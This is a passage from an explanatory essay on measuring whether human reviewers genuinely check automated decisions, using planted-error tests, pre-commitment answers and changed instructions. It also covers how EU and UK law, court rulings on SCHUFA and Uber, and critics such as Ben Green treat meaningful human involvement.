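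One weakness of the study is that some scores differed for a reason unrelated to the fault. The recalculation used later records, and the facts of a case can change, for example when a different adult becomes the suspected abuser. If an investigation found new information that raised the recalculated score, the case would look like one in which the worker had recognized that the original score was too low. De-Arteaga and colleagues think that these changes affected the scores less than the faulty queries did.

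They offer several reasons why the workers did comparatively well. The workers had heard the call and could look up the original records, which were correct even when the tool's inputs were wrong. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, as later recruits would not have. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, the workers had epistemic access that didn't depend on the tool.

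The workers may have corrected individual scores without realizing that the tool was broken. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that the workers might have detected the fault if the tool had displayed its inputs, though they might also have trusted that summary and stopped looking at the records. So people can respond to the facts of each case, as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking condition requires, and still fail to report a fault that affects hundreds of cases.

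### Answering before seeing the machine's answer

An organization can test whether reviewers who agree with a machine would have reached the same answer alone by having them record an answer before they see the machine's, then letting them change it. The informative cases are those in which the two answers differ. In these cases, a good reviewer adopts the machine's answer if it is right but not if it is wrong.

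*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested 46 doctors this way. Each answered 16 multiple-choice questions about skin conditions, then saw an AI's answer with links to its sources, and could revise their own. Overall accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When the doctor was wrong and the AI was right, the doctor switched to the AI's answer 64.3% of the time. When the doctor was right and the AI was wrong, the doctor resisted the AI's answer 64.6% of the time.

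These two rates determine d′, which measures how well someone tells good outputs from bad. The doctors' catch rate was 64.6%. Their false-override rate was 35.7%, the share of cases in which they kept a wrong answer despite correct advice. Together, these give a d′ of about 0.7, compared with 0.4 for the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues analysed. Unlike the people in those datasets, the doctors had almost no general tendency to accept or reject advice.

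Chanda and colleagues asked doctors to judge whether each source supported the AI's answer. When the AI was wrong, doctors resisted in 23 of 25 cases where they saw no support for its answer, but in only 8 of 23 where a source seemed to support it. These numbers are small, and doctors who already found the answer convincing may have read the source more generously. But the results suggest that an agency should include some planted drafts that cite a real law in support of the wrong conclusion. Reviewers who catch only unsupported errors may be checking that a citation exists without reading it.

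In everyday work, there is no set of known correct decisions to check reviewers against. Nevada's agency could have referees write down a provisional decision in one appeal in 20 before they see the tool's draft, and ask an independent panel to settle only the appeals in which the referee and the tool disagreed. This would take fairly little work, but the panel would never see the appeals in which both had made the same mistake.

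Writing an answer down first can also change how people behave. Someone who has committed to a decision may be less willing to accept the machine's version than someone who has read only that version. They have also had to look at the evidence, which a reviewer in a hurry might otherwise skip. The results therefore probably overstate how independent people are in ordinary work. An agency could estimate the size of this effect by planting the same kinds of error in appeals with and without the provisional decision and comparing the catch rates.

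### Changing the instructions

A low catch rate can mean either that reviewers can't find errors or that they aren't looking for them. To help separate these explanations, *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026), a protocol for testing AI judgment in science, introduces one known error into material with a verified answer and compares the results under neutral instructions with those under instructions to audit the material.

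Suppose referees catch 30% of planted errors in their normal work and 85% when someone tells them to audit the draft. They probably lack time or motivation in their normal work. A rise from 30% to only 35% would instead suggest that they lack skill or information. The 85% figure would overstate how well the agency is protected, because most of its drafts arrive without an instruction to audit them.

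The agency can also change what it wants from its referees and check whether outcomes change to match, as in the earlier example of new guidance on unpaid wages. The test works better if the agency first gives the guidance to a randomly chosen half of its referees, then to the rest. If only the first group starts overturning denials in unpaid-wage cases, the likely cause is the guidance rather than some other change at the agency.

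A referee could pass this test without much thought by reversing every denial that mentions wages. The agency should therefore include some cases in which the new guidance doesn't apply, such as that of a worker whose employer once paid her a day late, several years before she quit. Referees who understand the guidance will uphold those denials.

### Are planted errors like real ones?

Reviewers usually know that tests happen, as the airport officers did, and people tend to be more careful when they think someone is checking. This is an advantage only if they can't tell a planted error from a real one, because then they have to treat every draft as a possible test. Buser and colleagues mention a subtle problem that arises when they can tell, in which an officer presses the button, learns that the suspicious item wasn't planted, and wrongly concludes that the bag is safe. Airports partly deal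 with this by also running covert tests that aren't programmed into the X-ray machine. An agency could likewise submit a few invented appeals from outside, so that neither the referees nor the drafting software treats them differently.

Planting errors also makes errors more common. If a tool gets one draft in 1,000 wrong and the agency plants errors in another 3%, about 97% of the errors that referees see will be planted. Because of the prevalence effect, referees may catch a larger share of errors than they would without the tests. Airports count this as a benefit, since the fake weapons keep officers alert for real ones. But the catch rate applies only while the testing continues. An agency that tests its referees for a month, reports a catch rate of 95% and then stops testing can't assume that they will still catch 95% of errors.

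The hardest objection to answer is that the next serious failure may be of a kind nobody thought to plant. Suppose 60% of a tool's errors are wrong citations, of which referees catch 98%, and 40% are documents it failed to read, of which they catch 20%. Their overall catch rate is 67%, but an agency that plants only wrong citations will report 98%. The gap can widen if reviewers learn to recognize the planted errors. The airport that Buser and colleagues studied took its planted images from two libraries of about 1,000 each, which showed every item from four angles, and replaced at least 10% of the images a year. Officers' scores rose over the four years, but the researchers couldn't tell whether the officers had become better at finding weapons or just recognized the pictures.

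An agency can measure how well its reviewers cope with surprises, though no test can cover every possible failure. Each quarter, it could ask an outsider to invent a few kinds of error that the reviewers have never encountered, and score those separately from familiar errors. If reviewers catch 95% of the familiar errors and 40% of the new ones, the 40% figure is the better guide to how well they will catch errors when an update makes the tool fail in a new way.

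## What evidence of human involvement do laws and courts require?

An agency can plant errors to measure how often its reviewers catch mistakes, but someone who has lost a loan, a job or a benefit may need to know whether a human decided their particular case. In Europe, that can determine whether the decision was lawful. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone.

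An organization may make such a decision only if a contract makes it necessary, a law authorizes it or the person explicitly consents, as Rijo sets out in *Explaining automated decision-making* (2026). If the basis is a contract or consent, the person can also demand that a human review the decision. These protections apply only to decisions that are "solely" automated. If a signature were enough to make a decision human, a company could pay one clerk to approve every refusal, and the people it refused would have no rights under Article 22.

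The EU's data protection authorities said in their 2017 guidelines that an organization cannot avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by fabricating human involvement. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. If staff routinely apply machine-generated profiles to people without any real influence on the result, the decision still counts as solely automated.

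According to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019), the ICO, Britain's information regulator, said organizations should flag reviewers who routinely agree with an AI system and cannot demonstrate that they genuinely assessed its outputs, because the law may treat their decisions as solely automated. A careful reviewer with an excellent system would also agree with it nearly every time, but she could show evidence of her assessments.

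### The SCHUFA ruling

SCHUFA is a German credit agency that scores how likely people are to repay a loan. After a bank refused to lend to a woman with a poor score, she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA described its method only in general terms, and argued that it merely supplied information while the bank made the decision.

In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the loan applicant could have been unable to get an explanation from anyone, since the credit agency would say it had decided nothing and the bank would not know how the score was calculated. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was low.

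This is about as close as European law has come to treating an agreement rate as evidence. But the judges did not say how often a bank must follow scores before it "draws strongly" on them. Frequent agreement is also ambiguous, as it is in Catalonia's prisons, because loan officers may have reached the same conclusion from the same unpaid debts. Cases where an applicant's score was low by mistake would be more informative. If SCHUFA had confused someone with a bankrupt person of the same name and the bank refused the loan, the score probably decided the case.

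People who want to challenge a decision need to see how the organization made it. In February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled that organizations must explain the procedure and principles they actually applied. It also ruled that a company claiming a trade secret must submit the claim to a regulator or court instead of refusing to answer.

### Uber and Ola in Amsterdam

In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on cases that drivers had brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Some drivers in Britain and Portugal had lost their Uber accounts after the company accused them of fraud. Uber said that its software only flagged suspicious activity, that a specialist risk team then investigated, and that two members of the team had to agree before the company closed an account permanently.

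A lower court had accepted this explanation in 2021, but the appeal judges did not think Uber had supported it. Nobody from Uber had spoken to the drivers before closing their accounts, and the company gave no information about its employees' qualifications or knowledge. The court concluded that the employees' part in the decisions was little more than symbolic.

A rule that two employees must agree describes how a company is supposed to work. Uber needed evidence of what those employees did in these drivers' cases, such as which trips they examined and why they ruled out an innocent explanation. An override rate would have helped less. If Uber had shown that its team cleared 30% of the drivers whom the software flagged, that would have suggested that the team made a difference in general, but the team might still not have read the files of the drivers in court.

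The dispute with Ola was mostly about information. Ola deducted money from drivers for rides it considered invalid. The lower court had found, from the company's own description, that no person was involved before Ola made these deductions. The appeal court also ordered Ola to explain how it used "fraud probability scores" and profiles of drivers' earnings in its automated decisions. Uber had to explain how it set drivers' pay and divided work among them.

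Three years later the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) reports that between 2018 and 2022 Uber's software suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low ratings, and permanently removed those whose ratings stayed low. The regulator found that no person had assessed these decisions, and that Uber had told drivers too little about them. The case began with complaints by 171 French drivers. Uber has stopped the practice and appealed the fine, according to the EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*.

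In draft guidance from 2025, the Dutch authority also argued that real human involvement requires reviewers to have genuine authority to overrule an algorithm and to use it when warranted. A reviewer whose algorithm made no mistakes could therefore meet this standard without overruling anything.

### Britain's test of meaningful human involvement

Britain kept Article 22 after leaving the EU, then replaced it in February 2026. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person. Ministers can also specify in regulations what does or doesn't count as meaningful.

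Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the new law as more permissive, replacing a general prohibition with a framework based on safeguards. Organizations can now automate most of their significant decisions, although restrictions remain on decisions that involve sensitive data such as health records. They must inform the people affected, let them put their case and contest the decision, and provide a human review on request.

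A token reviewer can therefore still help an organization avoid these duties. Suppose a landlord's software rejects a tenant and an employee clicks "confirm" without reading the application. If the click counts as meaningful involvement, the tenant has no right under these rules to a human review, because a human has officially already made the decision.

The Act requires much less human involvement in decisions by the intelligence services. These decisions do not count as "entirely automated" if the process includes "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". A working reject button would probably be enough, even if nobody ever considered pressing it.

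The ICO published its interpretation of the main test in March 2026, as a draft for consultation. According to ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the reviewer should:

- assess the decision before it takes effect, when they can still change it
- have the discretion and authority to alter it
- have enough training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision

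These criteria apply to every decision about a person, so spot checks are not enough. An agency that audits 200 of its 10,000 rulings may learn a lot about its error rate, but in the ICO's view the audit does not make the other 9,800 rulings human decisions.

The ICO also says that designing or building a system doesn't count as involvement, because it happens long before anyone's case arises. This is compatible with Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's view that people can control a system through its design, because designers can do that without deciding individual claims. The ICO makes an exception for simple rules. If a shop decides which payment cards to accept and its software rejects the others, the shop made that decision.

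Employers often misjudge whether their hiring decisions are solely automated. The ICO examined firms that use automated tools to score job applicants, and ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports that most of them thought the tools only supported hiring managers' decisions. The evidence indicated that in practice these firms were making solely automated decisions. In one case study, a tool rates candidates red, amber or green. The manager was trained to review all the scores, but concentrates on the green candidates and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO counts those rejections as solely automated.

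An overall override rate would not show this. Suppose the tool scores 1,000 applicants and recommends interviewing only the 100 greens. The manager reads those and the 200 ambers, turns down 30 greens, invites 20 ambers and rejects all 700 reds at a glance. She has overridden the tool 50 times, a rate of 5%, and all 50 overrides might be excellent. But 700 people were rejected without anyone thinking about their applications, and her work on the other 300 doesn't change that.

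### What the ICO wants organizations to record

The ICO expects organizations to record how a person was involved in each decision. ICO's *Human review*, part of its audit toolkit, also recommends manageable caseloads and a log of every override, the reasons for it, and the considerations behind reviewers' final decisions. It suggests "mystery shopping" as an option, in which an organization deliberately supplies misleading information to check that its reviewers' input is meaningful. This resembles testing reviewers with planted errors, though the toolkit gives little detail on how to do it.

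An organization that makes solely automated decisions should also monitor what happens when people ask for a review. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) warns that frequent reversals may indicate a problem with the system. The ICO therefore treats reversals mainly as a reason to investigate the system, whereas in its 2019 warning it treated routine agreement as a reason to investigate the reviewer.

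As with appeals against Cigna's denials, though, a count of reversals can't show whether the decisions that nobody challenged were right.

The draft guidance will inform a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions, so the details may change. Hiring firms and others who met the ICO had asked for clarity and said one of their main difficulties was showing that human involvement was more than token.

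### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

The GDPR governs individual decisions, while the EU's AI Act regulates the systems themselves. Article 14 applies to systems that the Act classes as high-risk, which include many used for hiring, credit scoring and public benefits. Their makers must design them so that the people overseeing them can:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
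- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output, or decide not to use the system at all
- stop the system safely

Another article requires organizations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, two people must generally separately verify a match before anyone acts on it.

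These duties do not yet apply to high-risk systems. They were due to begin in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by EU safety law.

Article 14 mostly concerns what people are able to do, so it sets a standard of dispositional control. Such a standard suits systems that rarely go wrong. But a company could provide an override button, a clear manual and a warning about automation bias, and still not know whether its staff would catch an error. Awareness of automation bias is a particularly weak safeguard. The physicians in Pakistan had taken a course on evaluating AI output, and they still did worse when the advice contained planted errors.

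Better explanations may not solve this either. A 2025 EDPS paper on mistaken assumptions about oversight describes an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressant treatments with advice from a machine-learning system. When the advice was wrong but came with an easily understood explanation, their choices were significantly less accurate.

Authority and training also don't guarantee that overseers will pursue the law's aims. The same paper cites experiments by the European Commission's research centre with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. Some received recommendations from an AI system designed to reduce bias and others from one that was not, but participants were no more inclined to follow the fair recommendations. They tended to put their employer's interests ahead of fairness. Sterz and colleagues would say that these professionals lacked fitting intentions, the condition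 that these legal tests are least able to capture.

The EDPS also argues that a decision can be automated even if a human supervises it. In 2017 police in Durham, England, began using a tool that rated suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers made the final decision on custody or rehabilitation, but they frequently followed the tool. Where people rely this heavily on recommendations, the EDPS proposes a presumption of automation, under which an organization treats the system as though it were deciding alone and designs its safeguards accordingly. The paper doesn't offer this as a reading of the law, but the presumption would put the burden on the organization that holds the records, as the Amsterdam court did.

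### Why a required rate would backfire

None of these rules sets a minimum override rate or a maximum agreement rate. California's vehicle rules similarly made companies report disengagements but set no target for them. A quota would be easy to enforce because the software already records the numbers, but reviewers could meet it without thinking about the cases.

Suppose a law required reviewers to override at least 5% of drafts to prove that a human was in charge. Carla, who rejects every twentieth draft unread, would comply. Ana would have complied when 5% of her tool's drafts were wrong. But if the tool improved until only 10 drafts in every 1,000 were wrong, she could catch all 10 and still need to reject 40 correct ones to comply. In an office where each draft either grants or denies benefits, those 40 rejections would be wrong decisions.

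A required catch rate on planted errors would be harder to fake, because Carla would catch only about one in 20. But an organization that wrote its own test could plant only obvious errors, so a regulator would have to choose the errors or at least inspect them. The regulator would also need to check false overrides.

### Ben Green's critique

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examines 41 policies that call for human oversight. He argues that people are mostly unable to do what these policies expect, such as spotting an algorithm's errors and correcting its biases. He concludes that the policies can therefore do harm by legitimizing faulty or controversial systems. An agency can answer any objection to its algorithm by pointing to the human who makes the final decision, and can blame that person when something goes wrong.

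IBM's Watson for Oncology illustrates Green's concern. The program recommended cancer treatments, some of them unsafe. According to the EDPS, Watson's providers relied on oncologists to catch the mistakes, but many oncologists lacked the time or the understanding of the system to challenge it. The EDPS agrees with Green that organizations can use oversight to justify deploying a defective system, and adds that they may delay proper testing if they expect people to catch the defects.

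Green wants agencies to justify an algorithm before they adopt it, not to let machines decide alone. They would have to show that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision at all, and that there is evidence people can oversee it in the way proposed. The public would then be able to review that justification and reject it.

Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price offer a partial reply to Green in *Humans in the Loop* (2023). They share many of his doubts about people's ability to catch errors, but point out that a human can serve other purposes, such as treating the person affected with dignity, justifying the decision or slowing the process down. A referee who listens to a cook explain why she quit may be worth having even if the referee misses the same errors as the tool. But an agency that keeps its referees for the sake of dignity can't also present them as a safeguard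 against bad drafts.

Another reply is to design institutions on the assumption that overseers will sometimes be biased, careless or self-interested. The EDPS describes such a proposal by the legal scholar Johann Laux. He would rotate overseers, have several people share decisions, let those affected go to court, and require organizations to justify each system and publish the results of tests of their human oversight. Laux agrees with much of Green's argument, since he also wants evidence that oversight works. The main difference is that Laux thinks good design can make oversight worth relying on.

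The Uber cases offer evidence for both sides. The lower court accepted the company's risk team as real human involvement, as Green would predict. On appeal, under the same legal rule, Uber could show little about the team's work, so a requirement for human involvement can also help people challenge a bad system. But the drivers had to lose once and appeal first, and most people who lose their accounts won't sue.

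Green's proposal would require that work before a system goes into use. Nevada's agency, which these European rules don't cover, had its workers judge the accuracy of Google's tool before it went live. A rule like Green's would also have required the agency to find out how often referees notice the tool's errors.
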